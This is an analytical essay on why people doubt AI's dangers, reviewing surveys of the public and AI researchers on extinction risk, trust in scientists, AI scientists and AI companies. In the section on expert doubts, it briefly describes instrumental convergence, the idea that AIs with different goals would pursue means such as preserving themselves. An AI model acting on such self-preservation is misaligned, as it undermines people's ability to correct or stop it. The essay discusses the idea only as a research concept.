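The most detailed evidence on why people doubt AI's dangers is about three years old. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In an early survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

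For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and Lance Bush asked a new sample of 1,101 American volunteers whether they agreed with the statement, and why. They sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could count under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36 percent |
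| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 percent |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 percent |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8 percent |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8 percent |
| AI is not capable enough to do harm | 5 percent |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 percent |

The most common reason is that other problems should come first. A person could believe everything that AI researchers say about the risk and still put climate change first, and many of these comments mentioned climate change. Among younger respondents, 43 percent gave this reason, compared with 28 percent of older ones. Some of those who rejected the risk of extinction worried about other things, including one respondent who feared governments using AI on their own people more than they feared a rogue machine.

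Distrust of the people behind the warning does not appear among the themes. Moss and Bush reported one theme that came from only two respondents, who thought AI could do no harm without a body, so they would probably have reported distrust if dozens of people had mentioned it. The closest are a few comments about science fiction, such as "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which shows a poor opinion of somebody's judgment but hardly of scientists in general. Another respondent dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis", which is an appeal to science. A third thought AI was safe because the companies that make it can clearly control what it does, even though executives of those companies had signed the statement.

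There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The statement is about AI and names no speaker, so respondents may have had nobody to distrust. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people volunteer for studies, and presumably few people there distrust researchers. Moss also warns that stated reasons may be rationalizations. Omar, for example, doesn't want AI to be good at programming, and he would sincerely tell an interviewer that the test had flaws.

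Some of the reasons are also out of date. One respondent found the danger remote because Siri could not take dictation reliably, and another thought AI was only "taking information and rewriting it". In 2023, these were fair descriptions of many people's experience. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is doing more than rewriting, so anyone who still gives that reason in late 2026 either does not know about the evidence or rejects it. Views about which problems matter most have not necessarily changed in the same way.

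The forecasting panel gave newer reasons in spring 2026, when members explained their forecasts, including their estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before anything on that scale could happen. Others thought AI would make up a small part of the total danger this century because a catastrophe could happen in many other ways. These are more careful versions of "humans will stay in control" and "other problems matter more". But people who agree to answer a research institute's questions month after month are even less likely than Prolific volunteers to distrust researchers.

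### Experts have the same doubts

Members of the public who rejected the statement wrote that AI was not yet a threat, could not do harm or would stay under control, and many AI researchers have similar doubts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, mostly academics. Of these, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. In the same survey, 37 percent thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

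Among the experts Field surveyed, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve serious research and still be smaller than the people best known for warning about it think.

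Experts in AI are not necessarily experts in its dangers. Of Field's respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Respondents who knew the least about such ideas also worried the least. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But people might read about AI's dangers because they already worry about AI, in which case teaching the others would change less than Field hopes. The sample cannot show which explanation is right, because about 90 percent of the people he emailed did not reply and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program where he did the study.

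A much larger survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published in 2024, supports the same conclusion. According to Field, it covered thousands of authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, while the rest put it lower. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026.

The 2026 panel is more recent, and its experts were also far from certain. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. A layperson who thinks such a catastrophe unlikely therefore agrees with the typical expert, though one who calls it impossible does not. The experts were just as unsure about when AGI would arrive. The panel used a broader definition than Field's,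 under which AGI outperforms most professionals in every largely non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a three-in-four chance that this would happen by 2065 if it happened at all. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance that there will be no such agreement by 2065. There is no scientific finding on when AGI will arrive, so someone who does not expect it in their lifetime may be wrong but is not rejecting one.

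Specialists also argue about capability evidence and, like Ines, often suspect that test tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes this complaint about METR's original tasks, which had automatic scoring, seldom penalized mistakes and never required an AI to work with anyone else, as METR acknowledged. Witkin also objects that the human times came from a small and unrepresentative group of programmers. The estimates are imprecise too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left to show the limit of its ability.

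Records of real work largely support Ines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, AI agents working for the company's researchers completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates that agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmarks suggest they can do so on tasks of several hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

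Ines's doubt may not hold for long, though. OpenAI's figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 13 percent in March and nearly tripled in seven months. METR's staff also asked models to design new tests of AI ability. The staff judged none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. A doubt about practical work that was sound in the spring may have needed revising by the autumn, and a person who revises it is responding to evidence.

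Sometimes outsiders can't judge the evidence because the company has withheld it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who trusts METR completely could therefore reasonably be unsure how large the speedup was.

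### Does "AI denial" fit?

"Climate denial" is a familiar term for the rejection of climate science, and some writers now speak of "AI denial". In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) defines AI denial as the view that AI is bad for society, works poorly and will improve slowly. The definition is part of a scheme that sorts the stories people tell about AI in the American media by their position on these three points. Her examples of AI denial are *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and the writing of the psychologist Gary Marcus.

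Morris objects that AI is useful to many people. Chatbots gained 100 million users in two months, programmers rely on AI tools, and AI systems have found new mathematics and security flaws that human specialists had missed. These examples refute the claim that AI does nothing of value, and AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 strengthen the case against it.

Morris's definition is a poor measure of whether someone rejects evidence, because it includes disliking AI. Imagine two accountants who watch a chatbot prepare a simple tax return and still refuse to believe it can. One thinks AI is ruining society and the other finds it charming. They have rejected the same evidence, yet only the first fits the definition. The definition also does not distinguish claims about performance from claims about what a word means. Bender and Hanna argue that text-generating systems have no real understanding.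 Someone can accept a checked proof as evidence of what a system can do and still deny that the system understands the proof.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, a few weeks before Morris's article, Marcus discussed METR's latest graph. He accepted for the sake of argument that METR had made it carefully, and called Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He objected that success half the time is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that much of the recent progress probably came from attaching tools such as code interpreters to the models. The records from OpenAI support him on reliability. Morris can point out that Marcus has also called generative AI a scam and thinks its current technical approach will never succeed. The Riemann proof does not quite refute that prediction, since Lean is the kind of tool Marcus has in mind.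 But it shows that a model working with such a tool can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for over 150 years, which makes "will never succeed" much harder to defend.

The Swedish survey gives a rough idea of whether ordinary people hold the view that Morris describes, and none of its three groups matches it. The ambivalent group, who expected the most harm from AI, also mostly expected it to bring medical breakthroughs. The skeptics expected few benefits but also little harm. The survey had no question about how well AI works today, so it could have missed a small group of true deniers. Still, the view that AI is both useless and dangerous seems to be more common in books and newsletters than in the population.

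To call doubt about AI "denial" in the sense used for climate science, a researcher would have to show that the doubted claim is factual and well established, which rules out forecasts of extinction or dates for AGI. The researcher would also have to show that the person has seen the evidence, gives it less weight than equally good evidence on other subjects, and has no specific objection like Ines's.

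Driving shows how hard it is to establish that doubt about AI is denial. Many Americans still told Gallup that AI drives worse than people, while Morris notes that Waymo's driverless taxis have a better safety record than human drivers. But the data come from Waymo itself, its taxis run only in certain cities, and a respondent may have been thinking of the driver-assistance system in their own car. Someone who had read the data, had no objection to the method and still said that Waymo's taxis crash more often than human drivers would come much closer to denial.

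Under this definition, whether someone is a denier depends on why they doubt a result. If Omar refused to accept the Riemann proof because he feared for his job, he would be a denier, since he accepts other results that mathematicians have checked. Ruth would not be one if she refused because she distrusts mathematicians in general, since she would doubt their other results too.

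## Do people who trust science more see AI differently?

People who think well of science tend to think well of AI. In surveys covering more than 30 countries, they mostly expect more good from it than other people do, and in American surveys they are also more in favor of developing it. It is much less clear whether they see AI as more or less dangerous. Most of these surveys measure optimism about science, few measure trust in scientists directly, and none measures whether people accept a particular finding.

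### Optimism about science goes with optimism about AI

Palm and colleagues surveyed Americans in May 2024 and used regression to estimate the link between trust in science and views of AI. A regression coefficient is the average difference in an answer between people who are one step apart on one question and the same on everything else in the model. The table shows three of the questions in their models. Each model uses answers from about 1,190 people, and every scale runs from 1 to 7.

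| One step more agreement that... | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Benefits outweigh risks | Effects will be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science overcomes problems instead of creating new ones | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

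The top row shows what Palm and colleagues call trust in science, though it measures optimism. Lena, the pharmacist who thinks science creates new problems, scores 2 on it. An optimist who scores 6 and matches Lena on everything else in the model would, on average, score 0.68 points lower on concern about AI and 0.88 points higher on support for developing it. These differences are real, but each is less than one step on a seven-point scale, even though the two people are near opposite ends of the question about science.

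The optimist is unlikely to match Lena on the other two rows, because those rows measure attitudes to AI. The question about Silicon Valley mentions "collateral effects of AI", and somebody who expects science to solve problems will probably be happier to let its companies experiment. If the optimist rates that freedom one step higher than Lena does, the model predicts another 0.38 points of support, but these are counted under the Silicon Valley question instead of optimism about science. This is a little like testing whether exercise improves health after matching people on fitness. The coefficients in the top row therefore probably understate how closely optimism about science and attitudes to AI are related.

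The same pattern appeared well before ChatGPT. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 32,330 people that Pew Research Center ran in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Interviewers asked whether science had had a mostly negative, mixed or mostly positive effect on society, and whether AI had been a good or bad thing. Each step up the three-point science question multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.72, which would raise a 65 percent chance to about 76 percent.

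The link was statistically significant in 19 of the 20 economies, but views of science accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in opinion that the other factors left unexplained. Rice and Wu dropped the 14 percent of people who said "both" or "neither", did not know or refused to answer. The results therefore describe only people who picked a side, and many of those left out were presumably ambivalent about AI.

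More recent data are similar. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey results from interviews with 40,960 people in 24 countries, in rounds that began in 2024 and 2025. Among those with an opinion, 57 percent said AI was good for humanity. The researchers trained a model to distinguish these people from those who said it was bad, using 287 other questions and background details. Given one person from each group, the model identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The most useful question was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. Without it, the model was still right about 75 percent of the time, presumably because other answers carry some of the same information.

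The strength of the link varied between countries. In a group of ten that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. In another ten, including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, the figure was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Yet those four countries were the least optimistic about science and had the highest share of people who called AI good, at 66 percent. Some of that may be because about one in six people there had not heard of AI and so gave no opinion. Even so, people can welcome AI for reasons that have little to do with science, such as hopes for jobs or national strength.

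We would expect people who like new technology to tend to like AI too. The consistency of these results is reassuring about the surveys, but it is weak evidence about whether people believe what scientists report.

### Trust in scientists and trust in AI

In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026, *Beyond the machine*) asked 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom to rate their trust in university scientists and in AI from 1 to 7. Each additional point of trust in scientists went with 0.29 points more trust in AI in Japan and 0.14 points more in the United Kingdom. These figures compare people of similar age, education, politics and finances who had the same trust in government and in other people.

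Pickering and colleagues then added measures of optimism about AI, fear of it, and confidence in knowing how it could help. The coefficients fell to 0.25 in Japan and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. About a third of the British link therefore overlaps with these measures, while most of the Japanese link does not. This is the best evidence in these surveys that trust in scientists matters separately from optimism, although the model controls for optimism about AI, not about technology in general.

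Part of the link may come from the way people use rating scales. Some people give high numbers whenever a question is about trust, so they would appear to trust both scientists and AI even if the two opinions were unrelated. The models also include trust in government and in other people, which should remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

Which institution people trust also matters. Rice and Wu averaged trust in five institutions (scientists, government, the military, the news media and business leaders) and found that each additional point on a four-point scale went with 1.66 times the odds of calling AI good. That is nearly as large as the figure for views of science, but they note that the average hides differences between the five. Trust in business leaders had the strongest link with opinions of AI, and trust in the military had none. Flanders and Nungsari found that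 people who like the idea of experts making decisions leaned towards calling AI good. People with more confidence in government than their compatriots were sometimes more likely to call it bad, after controlling for their other answers.

People in a country with higher trust in science can still trust AI less. British respondents trusted scientists more than Japanese respondents did (4.76 against 4.19) but trusted AI much less (2.48 against 3.41). For *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 514 Danes in 2024, choosing Denmark partly because Danes have high trust in science. Only 18 percent agreed that they could trust generative AI, and 36 percent disagreed. So the relationship between trust in science and trust in AI among individuals in one country cannot predict how countries rank, because countries differ in their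 histories, media and use of rating scales.

The Danish results also show why trust in AI is a poor measure of whether people accept evidence about it. Among Danes, 41 percent agreed that generative AI gives comprehensible information, but only 14 percent agreed that it is reliable. A Dane who believes researchers' warnings that chatbots make things up has good reason to doubt their reliability, and that person's low trust in AI would result from their trust in scientists. In Japan, people who expected AI to replace them at work trusted it slightly more. They may have been rating its abilities, while others were rating whether it would benefit them.

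### Expected benefits rise, but perceived risk barely moves

Eom and colleagues ran a survey in October 2025 that separates the benefits of AI from its risks. The table compares people with low, moderate and high scores on the team's "cultural authority of science" index.

| View of AI | Low on the index | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly beneficial for society (top two answers) | 18.0 percent | 22.1 percent | 36.6 percent |
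| Support research that involves AI | 50.2 percent | 58.6 percent | 74.9 percent |
| Support federal funding for that research | 32.0 percent | 45.2 percent | 62.2 percent |
| Highly risky for society (top two answers) | 52.9 percent | 44.4 percent | 48.4 percent |
| Not risky or mostly not risky for society | 11.3 percent | 14.4 percent | 17.5 percent |

These figures are consistent with the survey's overall results, but some of the other tables contain errors. For example, the table breaking down support for AI research by party repeats the numbers for federal funding.

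Judging by the overall results, each group contains about a third of the sample, or roughly 840 people. In groups of that size, chance can easily produce a difference of up to five points. The 19-point rise in expected benefits is far too large to be explained by chance. The drop in perceived risk from the low to the moderate group is probably real too, but the four-point rise in perceived risk from moderate to high may be noise. Overall, people with more regard for science are clearly more hopeful about AI but at most slightly less worried about it.

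More members of the high group see high risk from AI (48.4 percent) than large benefits (36.6 percent). Three-quarters of the group also support research that involves AI, so at least 23 percent must both support the research and see high risk. The two views are compatible, especially as research that involves AI can include research on making it safe. A researcher who treated support for AI research as a sign that people reject evidence of risk would misread at least that 23 percent.

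Some of the rise in expected benefits probably comes from the optimism about science that the index includes. It is harder to explain why perceived risk stays flat, because in Palm's survey such optimism went with less concern. Perhaps the other two parts of the index, trust in scientific knowledge and deference to scientists, go with more perceived risk and offset the effect of optimism. But this is only a guess, because the two surveys were 17 months apart and used different questions about risk.

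*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) found that people in China who were generally more ready to trust automated technology saw slightly more benefit in AI (a coefficient of 0.02) and slightly more risk (0.07). The study measured trust in automated technology rather than trust in science, using 10,294 valid responses from a home-visit survey conducted across China between October 2024 and February 2025. People who knew more about AI also saw more benefit and more risk, and these associations were much stronger (0.40 for benefits and 0.17 for risks). Ding, Wu and Wang's explanation is that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to both good and bad information about it.

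Their results also show how opposite effects can cancel out. Some people believed that automated systems act in users' interests, a belief the study calls benevolence. Its link with willingness to use AI ran partly through perceived benefits and partly through perceived risks:

through benefits: 0.0280 × 0.3004 = 0.0084

through risks: −0.1979 × 0.0553 = −0.0109

In each line, the first number is the link between benevolence and the perception, and the second is the link between that perception and willingness to use AI. The two results add up to −0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the belief in benevolence went with seeing much less risk, so it would be wrong to conclude from the total that benefits and risks played no part.

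The risk line is negative because people who saw more risk in AI were slightly *more* willing to use it. Believing in benevolence went with seeing less risk, and through that with slightly less willingness. Ding and colleagues suggest that people may feel safe using a risky technology if they expect the government to control it.

The effects are small, and the analysis leaves out 3,677 people, over a third of the total, mainly because they answered "do not know" to key questions. It also cannot show that trust in *science* works the same way. It does show that a single question about risk can miss a lot.

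### Why climate change is simpler

*The Effect of Trust in Science and Media Use on Public Belief* (2023) combined 13 studies with 46,359 participants and found that people who trusted science more held views closer to the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change. The analysis treated different measures of those views as equivalent, including awareness of climate change, worry about it and attitudes towards it.

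That shortcut is reasonable for climate change, because people who accept the consensus are usually more aware and more worried too. It would not work for AI, because accepting the evidence can make people more worried, more hopeful or both.

Greater trust in scientists can go with either more or less worry, even when scientists mostly agree. People who trust scientists more tend to worry more about the climate, but in a study of vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, they were much less worried and more likely to believe in vaccines. With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficients were −0.44 for worry and 0.50 for belief. The simplest explanation is that trusting people move towards whatever scientists are telling them, and scientists warn about the climate but reassure people about vaccines.

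These are correlations, so trust may not be the cause. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes experiments with 3,761 people that raised trust in science but did not change participants' intentions to get vaccinated, wear masks or keep their distance.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, may be a closer parallel to AI because the scientists who can assess its dangers are often colleagues of those who develop it. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports that members of the public who trusted scientists most saw less risk than those who trusted them least, across all the products in the survey. If AI were simply another new technology, one would expect the same pattern. The Wisconsin results show little sign of it, perhaps because some of the best-known AI scientists have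 spent years warning the public about their own field.

Trust in scientists could affect perceived risk in at least two ways, both of which appear in research on climate change. Perceived risk may rise when people realize that experts are worried, as *Public perceptions about climate change mitigation in British Columbia's forest sector* explains. But trust in scientists can also lower perceived risk by giving people confidence that somebody will find a technical solution. On climate change, the first effect usually seems to be stronger. On AI, the two could be about equally strong, because researchers both warn of failures and promise ways to prevent them.

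Suppose people judge the risk of a serious AI accident in two steps:

risk = chance that a dangerous fault appears × chance that nobody fixes it in time

A man who pays little attention to AI researchers thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a dangerous fault in an AI system and a 75 percent chance that nobody will fix it in time. A woman who trusts AI researchers puts the chance of a fault at 60 percent because she has read their warnings, but she has also read about their work on monitoring AI systems and thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that nobody will fix it. Both therefore put the overall risk at 30 percent. A researcher who asked them only about that risk would conclude that trust makes no difference, even though it changed both of the woman's estimates.

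Eom and colleagues included some more specific statements. Of their respondents, 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 percent agreed with both. If trust raises belief in both warnings and promises, people high on the index should agree with both statements more often than people low on it. The published tables do not break these answers down by the index, so this prediction remains untested. The flat line for risk could also mean that trust in science has no effect on perceived risk.

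Politics may be another reason the climate results are clearer. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* describes a study of 26 countries in which people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left, especially in wealthier democracies and English-speaking countries. Someone may distrust climate scientists and doubt their findings for the same political reason, which would link trust and belief even if neither caused the other.

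AI does not yet divide Americans in this way. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans saw high risk for society, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats expected large benefits. Without politics shaping both trust in science and perceived risk from AI, any link between the two should be weaker than it is for climate change, even if trust matters just as much. If the parties take opposing positions on AI, the link may become stronger for reasons that have little to do with how people weigh evidence.

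### The missing survey

None of these surveys used the twelve-question scale that Cologna and colleagues developed to measure trust in scientists, and none tested how people respond to a particular finding. Pickering asked directly about trust in scientists, but paired it with trust in AI as a whole. The World Values Survey analysis used many questions about people's values, but its only outcome was one broad opinion of AI. The Wisconsin team asked about specific beliefs about chatbots, such as whether they can tell true from false, but did not publish the answers broken down by the science index.

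To answer this question, a survey would have to record each respondent's trust in scientists, their optimism about technology, and what they hope is true. It would also have to record how likely they think a specific claim is, both before and after they read a report that supports it.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI can reliably find a certain kind of software flaw. Before the report, people who trust scientists think this is 50 percent likely, while people who distrust them think it is 30 percent likely. Both groups consider the report four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The trusting group therefore moves to 80 percent and the distrustful group to about 63 percent. The distrustful group is still less convinced, even though it gave the report the same weight, and the gap between the groups has narrowed slightly, from 20 points to about 17.

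Now suppose both groups start at 50 percent, and the distrustful group gives the report a weight of only 1.7. The trusting group again reaches 80 percent and the distrustful group about 63 percent, but this time the whole gap comes from how much weight they gave the report. An interviewer who arrived after the report would record the same answers in both cases.

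## Does trust in science extend to AI scientists and AI companies?

People who say they trust scientists can still give little weight to a report about AI, because they may not have AI researchers in mind when they say so. Americans rate scientists who work on AI well below scientists in general. Political views predict Americans' distrust of science fairly well but hardly predict their distrust of AI scientists.

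### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked a national probability panel of U.S. adults the Annenberg center's thirteen questions, which cover credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit. Some panelists rated climate scientists in November 2023. In February 2024 and February 2025, half of the panel rated AI scientists and the other half rated scientists in general. The table shows some of the 2025 averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favorable.

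| Statement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Their findings have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| They share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Their work does not have unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| They give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| They are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
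| They do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| They do not feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the overall gap mainly to the belief that AI research has unintended consequences. Although that statement got the lowest rating of the thirteen, it accounts for only about an eighth of the total gap, slightly less than trustworthiness does. The average gap per statement is 0.52 for benefit, 0.46 for credibility, 0.44 for bias, 0.23 for prudence (the group that includes unintended consequences) and 0.11 for self-correction. So Americans don't see AI scientists as much more arrogant or careless than other scientists, but they are less sure that AI scientists are honest, share their values or do them any good. Someone who doubts an AI safety report probably doubts its writers' motives more than their skill.

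Many people have no firm opinion on whether AI scientists are trustworthy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures for February 2024, 28 percent agreed that they are, 27 percent disagreed and 45 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. For scientists in general, the figures were 55, 15 and 30 percent. Ratings of AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

### Is it general distrust under another name?

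Distrust of AI scientists does not follow the same political lines as distrust of science, as the next table shows. This suggests that people do not distrust AI scientists simply because they distrust science. The first row gives the difference between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings, and the other rows give the share of the variation between people that each set of factors explains.

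| | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberals and conservatives (5-point scale) | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation in ratings explained by ideology | 31 percent | 17 percent | 2 percent |
| Variation in ratings explained by ideology and news sources | 49 percent | 38 percent | 7 percent |
| Variation in support for federal funding explained by ratings and ideology | 61 percent | 46 percent | 20 percent |

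A rough calculation shows how different the two attitudes are. Explaining 17 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, and explaining 2 percent to about 0.14. Suppose that ideology affects views of AI scientists only by affecting views of scientists in general. Then

0.14 = 0.41 × correlation between views of scientists and views of AI scientists

and the unknown correlation is about 0.34. If the two were one attitude, it would be close to 1. The 2024 figures (20 percent for science and 7 percent for AI) give about 0.59, so the estimate is unstable, but it is well below 1 in both years.

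The true correlation could be higher, because ideology may also affect views of AI directly, in the opposite direction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. If liberals trust scientists more but like AI slightly less, the two effects partly cancel, so politics is a poor guide to how closely the two kinds of trust are related. The many people without a firm opinion also weaken any correlation.

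Two simpler questions give firmer evidence, because the Annenberg researchers asked both of all 1,555 panelists in the same interview in February 2024. Seventy-two percent had at least moderate trust in scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, but only 46 percent had as much trust in scientists working on AI. At least 26 percent of Americans must have trusted scientists but had little or no trust in AI scientists. They make up almost half of the 54 percent who had little or no trust in AI scientists. General distrust of science cannot explain their answers, though it might explain those of the other half.

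In the same interview, 37 percent trusted business leaders at least moderately. The figure for AI scientists is much closer to that than to the 72 percent for scientists, perhaps because many people picture AI scientists as employees of technology companies. The researchers did not specify who employed the AI scientists, so this is only a guess. An experiment could test it by describing the same researcher to some people as a university professor and to others as a company employee.

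Walter and colleagues did not test whether people who distrust AI scientists reject AI findings. Their closest measure was support for federal funding, which is a policy preference. Even for funding, the belief that AI science brings benefits predicted support about twice as strongly as the credibility of AI scientists did. Some people might also distrust AI scientists because they accept the evidence of harm from AI.

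The data could at least show how strongly trust in scientists in general correlates with trust in AI scientists. The half of the panel that rated scientists in general in November 2023 rated AI scientists in February 2024, so up to about 770 people answered the same thirteen questions about both. Walter and colleagues have posted their data and code online. If the files link each person's answers across the two rounds, anyone can calculate the correlation directly instead of relying on politics as I did above.

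The Annenberg Public Policy Center did not repeat the comparison in 2026 and asked about vaccine scientists instead. In its *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026), 54 percent of panelists called vaccine scientists trustworthy, compared with 55 percent for scientists in general. The center notes that this was after repeated public attacks on vaccine research. Climate scientists also scored about as well as scientists in general in Walter's study, so Americans do not automatically rate scientists lower when their field is controversial.

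Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI has not become political, "at least not yet". Regulation could change that. In the summer of 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans told the center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Trust in AI companies

Companies produce much of the evidence about AI, and people trust companies less than they trust scientists. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that the public relations firm Edelman measured a three-point fall in trust in technology companies going into 2026. Trust in almost every other institution Edelman covered, including health care and education, also fell, so the fall may have little to do with technology. Trust in technology companies was about 30 points lower in the United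 States than in China, and the difference was larger for AI companies. This may be partly because the Chinese government controls what people read about companies.

The AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey has more detail, although it dates from mid-2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' average trust was 3.42 for AI companies, 3.09 for governments and 3.99 for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers also asked whether the creators of these models put safety over profits, and scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average was 3.19, which means the share of respondents who answered "no" was 27 percentage points larger than the share who answered "yes".

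People who trusted AI companies less saw more risk from AI (a correlation of −0.39). So people who distrust the companies don't usually dismiss the dangers, even though company executives have issued some of the best-known warnings. They may mainly doubt the companies' reassurances, or they may have worried about AI first and then come to distrust the companies that build it.

Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between trust in companies and trust in governments, so a good part of people's distrust of AI companies may be distrust of institutions in general. They did not ask about scientists, so their results cannot show whether distrust of science is part of this general distrust.

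Worries about money and politics also affect how people see science itself. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026), a survey for Wellcome and the research group More in Common, found that 84 percent of Britons had at least some trust in science, but 36 percent thought that funders' interests ultimately shape scientists' research agendas and conclusions, so at least 20 percent must hold both views. About three in ten thought that science was too concerned with social and political causes, but only 13 percent saw a left-wing bias in it and 6 percent a right-wing one.

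For the Britons who trust science but suspect its funders, a source's credibility depends on who paid for the work. They might believe a university's study of a chatbot but doubt the same result from the chatbot's maker. A researcher who compared their general trust in science with their reaction to the maker's report would see trusting people reject evidence, and might wrongly conclude that trust in science makes no difference.

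### When discounting a company's evidence is reasonable

Scientists themselves treat a financial interest as a reason for caution, so a person can trust science and still doubt a company's report. How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the company is reporting. A report deserves weight to the extent that the company would be more likely to publish it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose a company would announce that its model had passed a safety test 90 percent of the time if the model is safe, and 60 percent of the time if it is unsafe, because the company can choose an easy test. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe, so a reader who thought the model 30 percent likely to be safe should move to 39 percent. Now suppose the company admits to an embarrassing incident. It might admit only 20 percent of real incidents but invent one, say, 1 percent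 of the time. The admission is then 20 times as likely if the incident happened, so a reader who thought the incident 30 percent likely should move to 90 percent.

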